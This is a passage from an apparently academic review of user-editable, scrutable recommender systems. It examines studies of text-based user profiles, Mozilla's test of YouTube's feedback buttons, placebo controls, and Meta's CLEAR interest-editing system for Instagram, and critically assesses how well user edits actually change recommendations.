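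People can also feel that they understand and control a recommender when they have seen only a mock-up of it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with many new controls. Users could choose, for example, how much their searches or friends' activity should count, and a coloured icon on each video showed which kind of data had influenced it most. On average, participants rated the transparency of the recommenders they already used at 2.95 out of 5 and that of the mock-up at 4.63. For control, the ratings were 2.77 and 4.51.

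But the mock-up had no recommender behind it, so moving a slider did not change the videos. Its designers also guided participants through it before they rated it. The results show that people liked the idea of these controls, but not that they would understand or successfully steer a real recommender that had them. Some participants said that just knowing the controls existed would increase their trust, even if they never used them.

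Before seeing the mock-up, participants also discussed the apps they already used. Twelve of the 19 felt they had limited control, although 14 accepted that actions such as liking or blocking could affect their recommendations. One said understanding the logic of an algorithm had not made them feel in control. Three said they felt empowered when their actions had immediate, noticeable effects, while others were frustrated when the effects were hidden or inconsistent.

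Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that designers make the link between an action and its result easy to see. This would help people learn as well as feel in control, provided the action really caused the result. Because a video feed changes constantly, an app could show the same feed with and without a blocked channel to make clear what the block changed.

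## User profiles written in plain language

The recommenders described so far let users correct keywords, weights or sliders. Others describe each user in ordinary sentences, which the user can rewrite. Language models can now write such a profile and recommend from it, so the same sentences could both explain the recommendations and let the user control them. In tests, however, edits often changed the recommendations only slightly, and in one system they barely changed their order. The largest trial with real users ran for eight weeks on MovieLens, but the sentences people edited had no effect on what the site recommended.

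### Why ratings and hidden vectors are hard to correct

Suppose a viewer has rated 200 films, including 40 war films they mostly enjoyed, and is now tired of war films. If the site bases its recommendations on ratings, the viewer can only delete or lower those 40 ratings one at a time. Lowering them would also misrepresent what the viewer thought of films they liked.

Many recommenders convert the ratings into a hidden vector, a list of numbers for each viewer. Each film has a list of the same length, and the recommender predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

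$$\hat{r} = \sum_k u_k v_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the viewer's $k$-th number and $v_k$ is the film's. Software chooses all these numbers to fit the known ratings, so none has a name. If war films tend to have a high first number, reducing the viewer's first number will push war films down the list, along with every other film that has a high first number. Showing viewers the vector would therefore do little to help them correct it.

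### Sentences about groups of films

Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, replaced the vector with statements about tags, the short labels that MovieLens users attach to films. Their software averages a person's ratings of all the films with a given tag, on a scale from −1 to 1. It also looks for pairs of tags that change the picture. Suppose someone gives six science fiction films −1, and gives four others, all about space exploration, an average of 0.5. The average for science fiction is −0.4, and the weight for the pair is the difference:

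$$0.5 - (-0.4) = 0.9$$

The software describes a person's tastes in statements such as "You don't like science fiction movies unless they are about space exploration." It chooses statements that are strong, statistically reliable and relevant to many of the person's films. Removing a statement sets its weight to zero, so one correction can have the same effect as changing dozens of ratings.

In a test of the method, 122 people each rated 20 to 80 films. In a second session, they checked up to five statements about themselves. If a statement was wrong, they could accept a shorter version of it.

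| What people accepted | Statements with one tag (417) | Statements with two tags (143) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole statement | 57% | 34% |
| Only the part about the first tag | – | 33% |
| Only their opinion of the example film | 36% | 31% |
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |

People evidently found plenty to correct, but their corrections did not clearly improve the recommendations. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the best version rose from .748 to .751, and a version that ignored films' popularity fell from .543 to .530. Neither change was significant. One reason may be that the software replaced each rejected statement with the next one on its list, which the person had not checked and which could easily have been wrong too.

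Participants rated the recommended films in the same session, from a list that already took into account the corrections they might make. Like the TasteWeights participants, they never saw what difference their changes had made.

### From a short text to a ranking

Tags limit what a user can say. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed letting users write anything they liked. Software would summarise a user's history in a text short enough to check, then base its recommendations on that text alone.

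Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a system of this kind for films and hotels. It works in a loop:

1. Software picks five features that matter in a person's reviews, such as "pool" for a hotel guest who often mentions pools, and collects reviews that mention them.
2. A language model condenses these reviews into a short profile.
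3. A smaller language model, GPT-2, reads the profile together with the title of a film or hotel and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. Sorting by predicted rating gives the recommendations.
4. The user edits the profile, and the software repeats the third step with the new text.

Radlinski and colleagues' proposal includes an example of what an edit should achieve. A viewer dislikes *The Hangover*, a comedy about a drunken stag party, and the generated summary includes "I don't like romantic comedies". The viewer changes this to a dislike of drunken behaviour and young people's antics, and adds a liking for more refined romantic comedies. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday*. Changing the rating of *The Hangover* could not have made this correction, because the rating was right but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. The recommendations are illustrative and did not come from a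 working system.

Editing a profile can change a system's predictions only if the system uses the text to make them. In the system that Ramos and colleagues built, the text is the only information about the user that GPT-2 receives. *TEARS* (2024) links the text to a hidden vector and can blend the two, so an edit may change only part of what determines the ranking. *CLEAR* (2026) applies an edited interest throughout an existing recommender, from the choice of candidates to the final ranking. Other systems show a profile that describes the user but don't use it to rank items. The two kinds of profile can look identical on screen, so users of a commercial service such as Instagram cannot tell from the text alone whether the service uses it to rank items.

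### What editing the text does to the ranking

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested requests to see more or less of a topic, using histories from the public MovieLens-25M dataset. The topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each topic and each direction (more or less), the researchers edited the profiles of ten users, which gave 940 cases per direction. Each case had 100 films to rank, 50 of which fitted the topic.

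They measure how often a fitting film ranks above a non-fitting one, as a share of such pairs. A random order scores .5 on average. The table gives the change in this share, which should be positive for "more" and negative for "less".

| Test | "More of this" | "Less of this" |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence added to the profile | +.048 | −.027 |
| Whole profile rewritten by a language model | +.059 | −.038 |
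| One sentence added, genres only | +.110 | −.065 |
| One sentence added, content warnings only | +.032 | −.017 |
| One sentence added, films ranked by similarity to the profile | +.064 | +.047 |
| One sentence added, film descriptions state whether the topic applies | +.130 | −.168 |

With 50 films of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs, so adding a sentence that asked for less of a topic had a net effect on about 67 of them. For "the dog dies", it was about three. Zhou and colleagues describe the steering as generally successful, but someone who wanted to avoid films where the dog dies would have got almost the same list as before. The average effects are statistically significant, though the calculation treats repeated tests on the same ten users as independent.

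Much of the problem was that the language model did not know which films the request applied to. When the film descriptions included that information, requests for less of a topic worked about six times as well. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a larger current one would probably know more about the films. Llama also refused or misread so many requests about sensitive topics that Zhou and colleagues left out 53 of the original 128 content warnings.

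Ramos and colleagues reported that their system's profiles made preferences easier to adjust, but the system had a more basic problem. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed that it predicted ratings about as accurately as first reported, then tested how editing a profile affected the order of films. They wrote a profile for a fan of romantic comedies, replaced it with one for a fan of dark crime thrillers, and used the system to score 330 films with each.

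| Films | Average predicted rating, romance profile | Change with the crime profile | Average change in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.10 | +.06 | None |
| Action | 4.01 | +.07 | Down 3.9 places |
| Crime | 4.00 | +.09 | Up 3.9 places |

Romance films still had the highest average rating. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%, and the differences between genres were not significant. The edit raised all the ratings by similar amounts, so the ranking barely changed.

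To see why, it helps to split each predicted rating into three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{generosity of the user} + \text{appeal of the film} + \text{match between them}$$

One person's film ranking can differ from another's only through the match between each person's profile and each film. Across 25 real profiles and 24 films, this match accounted for 4% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model saw only film titles, and 16% when it also saw descriptions. The profile's effect on how high the ratings were overall accounted for nearly half.

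Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training data, which contained only films people had chosen to watch and review. A fan of romantic comedies who never watches crime thrillers leaves no ratings of them, so the data held few examples of bad matches. The model could predict most ratings well enough by learning who rates generously and which films people like. When the researchers mixed a film each user had liked with 99 the user had never reviewed, the model ranked the liked film barely better than chance. A conventional recommender trained to rank films rather than predict ratings did much better.

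The researchers write that users of such a system control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended". They conclude, more favourably, that users can edit their profiles to steer predictions towards reality, but the experiments support this only for the general level of the ratings. The training is at fault, though, and a text profile may work much better in a system trained to rank.

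Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, had more success by attaching a text profile to conventional recommenders. Their system, CCBR, converts the profile into a vector that the recommender can use to score items. They tested it on clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens-20M and songs from the Million Song Dataset. A language model added or removed one attribute at a time, such as a genre or colour, and the researchers counted how many of the top 20 recommendations had that attribute.

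Removing an attribute generally made it rarer in the recommendations, and adding one made it more common. The effects for films were larger than with *TEARS*, but they were weak for drama, which applies to about half the films, and close to zero for rare kinds of clothing. Using the text also made recommendations less accurate. With one of the conventional recommenders, the ranking score fell by 6% for films, 16% for clothes and 28% for songs, although a newer text encoder recovered part of the loss. For known users, CCBR can avoid some of this loss by using a vector from their past behaviour instead of the text, but the text then only accompanies the prediction.

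Taste in music may also be hard to put into words. *Audio Prototypical Network for Controllable Music Recommendation* (Öncel, Penaloza and colleagues, 2025) represents a listener's taste with audio clips instead, and again simulates the corrections.

Stated dislikes caused problems in both *SteerEval* and CCBR. In *SteerEval*, ranking films by their similarity to the profile backfired, because a sentence about not wanting horror films makes the profile more similar to descriptions of horror films. CCBR did not respond consistently to "dislikes horror" until Öncel and colleagues trained it on profiles that included dislikes. Few people would guess that, with either failing version, a user who dislikes horror would do better to delete every mention of it than to state the dislike.

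Researchers or language models, not users, wrote all the edits in these tests, usually changing one well-defined preference at a time. People did judge profiles for Ramos and colleagues, but they rated only the quality of the writing and did not try to steer the system.

### Eight weeks of editing on MovieLens

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, gave 1,775 active MovieLens users access to a page with three editable texts describing what they had liked recently, what they had liked over the years and what they seemed to dislike. The trial ran from 29 March to 24 May 2025. A pop-up announced the texts, a button on the home page led to them, and using them was voluntary.

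For the two long-term texts, software grouped the tags of a user's highest-rated and lowest-rated films by topic, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a sentence about each group. The model based the recent text on the genres, actors, directors, years and languages of films the user had rated highly in the past year. After enough new ratings, it rewrote the texts, taking the user's edits into account. The edits did not affect MovieLens's recommendations.

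Over the eight weeks, 216 people (12%) edited a text at least once, and they made 1.9 edits on average. What they changed depended on the text:

- **Long-term likes:** they left nearly two-thirds of the sentences as they were.
- **Recent likes:** they often reworded the description without replacing it.
- **Dislikes:** they deleted or completely rewrote more than half of the sentences.

The dislikes were often implausible. One user deleted a statement that they tended to dislike films with strong female characters, "such as Sarah Michelle Gellar", and wrote "Reality TV is garbage" instead. The model was summarising the tags accurately. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 sets of summaries and found that 98% matched their source topics. But a film's tags may have nothing to do with why someone disliked it. Another user explained that they had been watching films with a girlfriend who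 disliked complicated plots, which no one could have worked out from the ratings.

Editing peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts were coming to match people's own views, but people may instead have lost interest in the page.

Users who edited their profiles were also more active on the site. Those who made one edit viewed 42 films on average, compared with 13 for those who made none. Users with one edit and users with more both changed about 2.5 old ratings each, while non-editors changed 1.1. Sun and colleagues say that editing led to deeper engagement, but the trial had no control group. They adjusted for activity in the previous eight weeks, but this doesn't account for someone who became keener on films in April, who would both visit more and have more chances to edit. They also describe the 1,559 people who made no edits as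 having read and reflected on their profiles, although this group includes every eligible user who never opened the page.

The measures of understanding were weak. Only 26 of the editors completed a survey, rating how useful the page was for understanding their preferences and how easily they could understand why MovieLens recommended particular films. Their ratings were not obviously better than those 266 users had given the old profile page. The question about recommendations was also misleading, because people had to explain them "based on your interest summary profile", which was not used to produce them. Nobody tested whether people could predict what MovieLens would recommend.

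Sun and colleagues also compared how four people described their taste before and after the trial. Three descriptions became more specific, while the fourth went from a general account to naming two films. Editing may have helped some of these people think about their own taste, which is close to what Kay wanted from open user models. They could not have learned how their corrections affected the recommendations, because the recommendations did not change in response.

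The researchers suggest that errors in a summary can be useful because they prompt people to reflect. In this trial the errors did little harm. If the recommendations had depended on the text, the mistaken dislikes would have affected everyone who did not correct them, and 88% of participants edited nothing.

### When the text looks simpler than the system

A profile in plain language encourages users to assume that the system reads it as a person would. Unlike a slider or a keyword cloud, which looks like part of a machine, a well-written sentence gives no hint of the calculation that follows. Someone who adds "no films where the dog dies" sees that sentence in the profile and can reasonably think that the system has understood it. In *SteerEval*, however, the same request hardly changed the list of recommendations.

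The text can also be sound but very incomplete. Balog and colleagues called one version of their recommender fully transparent because it used only the statements it displayed. But the most accurate form of that version also used each film's popularity, which the statements did not mention. It scored .748, and recommending the most popular films scored not far below that, at .721. A user who tried to explain the recommendations from the statements alone would have missed much of the reason for them.

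None of these studies tested whether fluent profiles mislead people about the system, so this risk is plausible but not established. The loan study described earlier offers some related evidence, since people with the free-text chat were especially likely to abandon correct answers for the system's bad advice. On the other hand, people readily rejected sentences about themselves, both in Balog and colleagues' study and on MovieLens. People know their own taste well enough to spot a false claim about it, but they don't know how the system uses the sentence. They could therefore correct the profile well and still be wrong about what their correction will do.

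Designers can reduce this risk by making the recommender depend only on the text, but CCBR's results suggest that this can make recommendations much less accurate. They can also tell users what else affects the recommendations, such as popularity or past ratings. A preview of each edit's effect might have helped the YourNews users who damaged their keyword profiles, and it could also show people when an edit would move no film into or out of the top 20.

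## YouTube's feedback buttons and Instagram's editable interests

Commercial video services let people correct their recommendations but rarely show whether a correction worked. In a large experiment on YouTube published in 2022, the most effective control prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations, and the weakest prevented about a ninth. Instagram now lets users read and edit a list of the interests it has inferred, and in October 2026 its owner, Meta, published evidence that these edits change the feed. But many of the matching videos would have appeared without the edit, which makes it hard for users to learn from the result.

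### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the Mozilla Foundation's test of YouTube's controls. The foundation is a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. The study's 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own kinds of feedback, with a different kind for each group. In a control group, it sent nothing.

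The researchers then paired each rejected video with every later recommendation to the same person and counted the pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. For example, one volunteer rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films and later got a list of the scariest opening scenes. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, selected with the help of an early version of a similarity model. Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates for these pairs, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented.

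| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among the pairs checked | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Because Mozilla assigned the controls at random, the differences are good evidence that all four had some effect. But participants pressed the same button whatever they objected to. In ordinary use, people can block a channel they dislike or choose "Not interested" for a single video, and matching the control to the objection might work better. The research assistants also decided what counted as similar, but someone who rejected one list of horror films might have been happy to see another.

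Gadget Review's *How To Trick The YouTube Algorithm Into Serving You Better Content* reports that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted content in controlled tests, a much higher figure than Mozilla's. The difference may be because testers can use accounts with a short, uniform history, while Mozilla's volunteers kept watching whatever they liked.

"Don't recommend channel" is also the easiest of these controls for a user to check, because it names something specific. Without feedback, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With this control, the share fell to about 0.1%, so it usually worked but not always. Some of the exceptions may have occurred because people found the channel again through search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains them all. The control also reduced similar videos from other channels more than any other control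 did, so a user who thinks it only blocks one channel has an incomplete mental model of it.

### What YouTube users concluded

For *‘Nothing changed’*, Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had installed the extension. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had changed, and 23.0% described a mixed result. Respondents had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they were probably less satisfied than most users.

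Every control had a measurable effect in the experiment, but the effects were very hard for one person to see. The experiment therefore does not support Mozilla's summary, which reports that people feel the controls change nothing and adds "They're right." Across all pairs, not only those the assistants checked, about 2.3% of recommendations in the control group were bad, or 23 in every 1,000 recommendations after a rejected video. If the controls work equally well across all pairs, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce this to about 13 and "Not interested" to about 20. Chance alone would typically move a count of 23 up or down by about five, so even someone who kept a careful tally could miss the effect of "Not interested".

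Users could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the controls' effect. Bad recommendations became rarer over time after a user rejected a video, although the controls' effectiveness did not change significantly. Mozilla suggests that popular topics change, or that YouTube gradually gives less weight to an interest that a person doesn't pursue. Someone who clicks "Not interested" and sees fewer such videos a month later may credit the button with a decline that would have happened anyway.

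With so little information, people developed their own methods. Some searched for topics they wanted YouTube to notice, opened new accounts for particular videos or avoided letting the cursor hover over a thumbnail. Others avoided videos they would have enjoyed because they feared YouTube would recommend too many similar ones. When unwanted videos came back, some people blamed their own accidental clicks and others blamed YouTube. One wrote that "the algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". Mozilla did not test these theories, and respondents could hardly have tested them either.

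People gave more feedback when it was easier to give. Volunteers who saw the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for a separate group who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not significant because a few people gave very large amounts. When the researchers left out anyone with more than 50 submissions, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. So effort is one reason people rarely correct a recommender, but making the button easier to use doesn't help them find out what it does.

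### YouTube's reply and later changes

YouTube responded that its controls apply to a video or channel and do not block whole topics or viewpoints, as Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports. The company also said that the study did not take into account how its systems work, according to The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. The first objection is fair for part of the measure, because Mozilla counted a recommendation of a similar video from another channel as a failure. But users had little way of knowing what YouTube intended. According to its help page on how recommendations work, dislikes and "Not interested" help to determine "what to avoid recommending in the future", which could easily include similar videos.

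The experiment reflects YouTube as it was in 2022, and the company has since changed several of its controls. In June 2026, it removed dislikes from Shorts, its short videos (Dent, 2026, *YouTube Shorts nixes 'dislikes' and lets you double the playback speed*). In October, reports spread that it was hiding the dislike button on ordinary videos too, which YouTube denied (Schoon, 2026, *YouTube says it's not hiding the dislike button*). The button was moving into a menu, but only for creators viewing their own videos (Ramesh, 2026, *Can users still thumbs down?*).

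Users can also delete their past feedback by clearing all "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" selections, as YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains. This makes corrections reversible, but clearing them all at once won't show a user which one caused a problem. YouTube says only that such feedback "may be used" to tune recommendations.

The largest change is the custom feed, which users create by describing what they want to watch. YouTube began testing it in 2025, describing the test as a way to "update your existing Home feed recommendations by entering a simple prompt" (notice quoted in Tubefilter, *Will YouTube's new promptable feed replace the recommendation algorithm?*). YouTube released it more widely in the US in May 2026 (Android Authority, *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want*, 2026) and announced it as a full feature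 in September (Keverenge, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, 2026).

By late October, users could save three feeds, or eight with a Premium subscription (Sharma, 2026, *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*). The feature was still limited to signed-in viewers in the United States using English, and an unused prompt expired after 30 days (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*).

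YouTube's help page for custom feeds gives the example of asking for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. The user can change the prompt and look at the new results, which is much faster than clicking "Not interested" and waiting. But the custom feed is separate from the ordinary Home feed and doesn't correct it. Suppose someone watches one woodworking video and YouTube fills Home with woodworking. They can create a meditation feed, but that won't show them what YouTube has concluded about woodworking or remove it. Videos watched in the custom feed also go into their watch history and may influence Home, so a few evenings of meditation videos could change the main feed without their asking.

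Other companies have announced similar features. Elon Musk said in 2025 that by November or December, users of X would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok. The feature had not launched when Tubefilter reported on YouTube's first test.

Typed requests also depend on people being able to say what they want. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All found their feeds repetitive, but nine had trouble saying what they would prefer. Three had tried marking posts "not interested", and one of them complained that the app replaced those posts with more from the same category.

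Xie and Qi's prototype instead starts by describing the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offers several changes the user can click on. In a test with 28 people, its users explored 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves. Several interviewees had not realised how narrow their feed was until they saw the description, so seeing one may help people decide what to correct.

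### Settings that do nothing

The button given to Mozilla's control group was a *placebo control*, a setting that appears to work but doesn't do what it promises. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied such settings with an experimental social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They often took responsibility for unexpected results, even when the control was random.

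One control was a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be, and its placebo version shuffled them. The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, according to a later paper that Vaccaro co-wrote, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). The later paper's own experiment found a much smaller effect. The researchers showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed for 60 seconds, with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the same scale, and it involved the working slider.

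Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier slider may have had a real benefit even when it was random. People in the first experiment saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them new ones. In the later experiment, they could keep scrolling. Most people also ignored the controls, and only 28% of those who had the placebo slider used it.

The later results weaken the claim that placebo settings make people much happier, but people still could not reliably tell which settings worked. Using either slider was associated with slightly stronger feelings of control, and the estimated association was at least as large for the placebo. The estimates are imprecise, and people had only a minute to notice anything wrong. Even so, these results are a good reason to distrust satisfaction or a feeling of control as evidence that a system is scrutable. A test also has to check whether the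 output changed as the user intended and whether the user can tell that it did.

### How an edit reaches the Instagram feed

*CLEAR* describes a system that addresses the first of these requirements. Meta's engineers built it for Instagram and Facebook, and Instagram users see its list of interests in Your Algorithm and Tune Your Explore. The system lets people name an interest in their own words, while more common controls adjust single items, followed accounts or topics defined by the service. The paper's examples of these more common controls are ones that TikTok announced in 2025 and Google's page for managing interests.

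Suppose Instagram has inferred that a user likes reality TV, and the user removes this interest and adds painting. The system handles the two kinds of interest differently:

1. A language model reads a selection of the user's recent activity and proposes interests, such as reality TV.
2. The software searches the user's history for events that support each proposal. It drops those with too little support, merges duplicates and displays a selection of the rest.
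3. The user removes reality TV and adds painting. Instagram stores these edits separately from its own inferences, and they take priority until the user changes them. Painting needs no support from past activity.
4. Several search methods look for painting videos and add them to the videos that Instagram was already considering.
5. The ranking software temporarily favours painting videos and can reserve a few of the top places for them. Other software filters out or demotes reality TV.
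6. A counter tracks how much painting the user has recently seen. It holds back further videos if there have been too many and requests more if there have been too few.

The third step matches EluciDebug's rule that the system should always honour feedback. An inferred interest can fade when the user stops watching related videos, but an explicit correction doesn't, so it can outlast the user's own interest unless they read the list and remove it. The fourth step matters because ranking can only reorder the videos Instagram has already found, so ranking painting higher has no effect if none of those videos is about painting.

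An interest can pass a check against a user's history even if the user doesn't have that interest. Meta asked 393 people to rate 7,261 displayed interests, and they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests people rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested, 29% passing interests, and 21% no personal interest. Many of these mistakes resemble recommending toys to someone who bought one as a gift.

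The list is also incomplete. In a separate test, Meta could match only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to at least one interest. When Meta required at least three supporting events instead of none, the share of interests that matched a reference profile rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the reference profile that the list covered fell from 46.2% to 28.7%.

Even a complete list of interests would not fully explain the feed, because Instagram's ordinary recommender still uses representations that users cannot see. The 88.5% figure therefore measures how well the list describes the person, not the recommender. *CLEAR* also does not describe a way for users to open an entry and see the evidence for it, which Kay's imaginary newspaper reader could do.

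### How often the edits worked

Among users who watched more than ten videos after declaring new interests, Instagram showed a matching video later that day for 79.6% of those interests on average. A separate language model, which could examine the videos, judged 87.2% of a sample of matches to be on topic.

To find out how much of this was due to the edits, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with successive parts of the system switched off. The losses below are decreases in the share of new interests that received a matching video the same day.

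| Part switched off | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extra weight for new interests in the ranking | 8.7 |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 |
| Searches for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All of these | 33.5 |

The losses from individual parts depend on the order in which Meta removed them, but the total does not. It is strong evidence that editing the list changes what people see. It also implies that Instagram would have shown many of the matching videos anyway. The experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match than the 79.6% figure, so combining the two gives only a rough estimate of how many:

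$$\frac{79.6 - 33.5}{79.6} \approx .58$$

By this estimate, nearly six in ten of the interests that received a match would have received one without the edit. This is plausible because people often add interests they have already shown in other ways. Someone who adds painting may already have been watching videos about watercolours.

It is harder to tell how well Instagram removes interests, because *CLEAR* doesn't report how often suppressed interests reappeared under the existing filter. Meta compared that filter with the same filter plus extra demotion of similar videos. The demotion cut the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after seven days, 15.3% after 14 days and 24.0% after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so if half of the suppressed interests reappeared on the same day under the existing filter, the demotion would reduce this to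 about 44%, but if one in ten did, it would be about 9%.

People had mixed reactions to the matching videos. They liked 11.55% of them, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, and also used content controls more favourably. But they skipped matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each.

These figures compare different videos without random assignment, so the edits may not have caused the differences. People may press "like" on a painting video partly to tell Instagram they want more, much as Mozilla's respondents rewatched videos to teach YouTube. They may also want some painting videos in their feed without wanting to watch each one to the end. A company might conclude that the edits made the feed worse if it looked only at viewing time, but better if it counted likes.

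### What a user can learn from an edit

The estimate above suggests that when a person adds painting and soon sees a painting video, the natural explanation, that the edit worked, is often wrong. The person cannot compare their feed with the one they would have had without the edit. Meta needed randomised groups to measure the difference.

A painting video that appears soon after the edit is probably better evidence that the edit worked than one that appears later, because Instagram has had less time to show one by coincidence. Over the following days, the effect of the edit becomes harder to separate from that of the user's own behaviour, because the ordinary recommender also suggests more painting videos if the user watches them. If Instagram then holds back painting because the user has seen a lot of it, the user may think the edit no longer applies. Learning from what the user watches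 and limiting repetition could both improve the feed while making it harder to understand.

Labels on the videos could help, but labeling every match "because you added painting" might mislead users, since the label would also appear on videos that the ordinary recommender had found without the edit. The system records which interest a video matches separately from where the video came from. Instagram could make the label more accurate by using it only when the edit had brought the video into consideration or moved it up the ranking. A preview of the feed with and without the new interest would also give users some of the information that Meta gets from its experiments.

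*CLEAR* does not report any test of users' mental models. It calls the list "legible" because people can judge whether the entries describe their interests. They can do this without understanding how Instagram chooses videos.

Meta's experiment could have been the basis for such a test. Users with every part of the tested system switched off could still add painting as an interest, but nothing in that system would bring them painting videos, so the setting was close to a placebo. Meta could have asked these users and those with the full system whether their edits had worked. If both groups had said yes equally often, believing that the edits worked would have been poor evidence of understanding. Meta could also have asked people to predict how adding or removing an interest would change the next 50 videos, and checked whether those who had made more edits under the full system predicted better.
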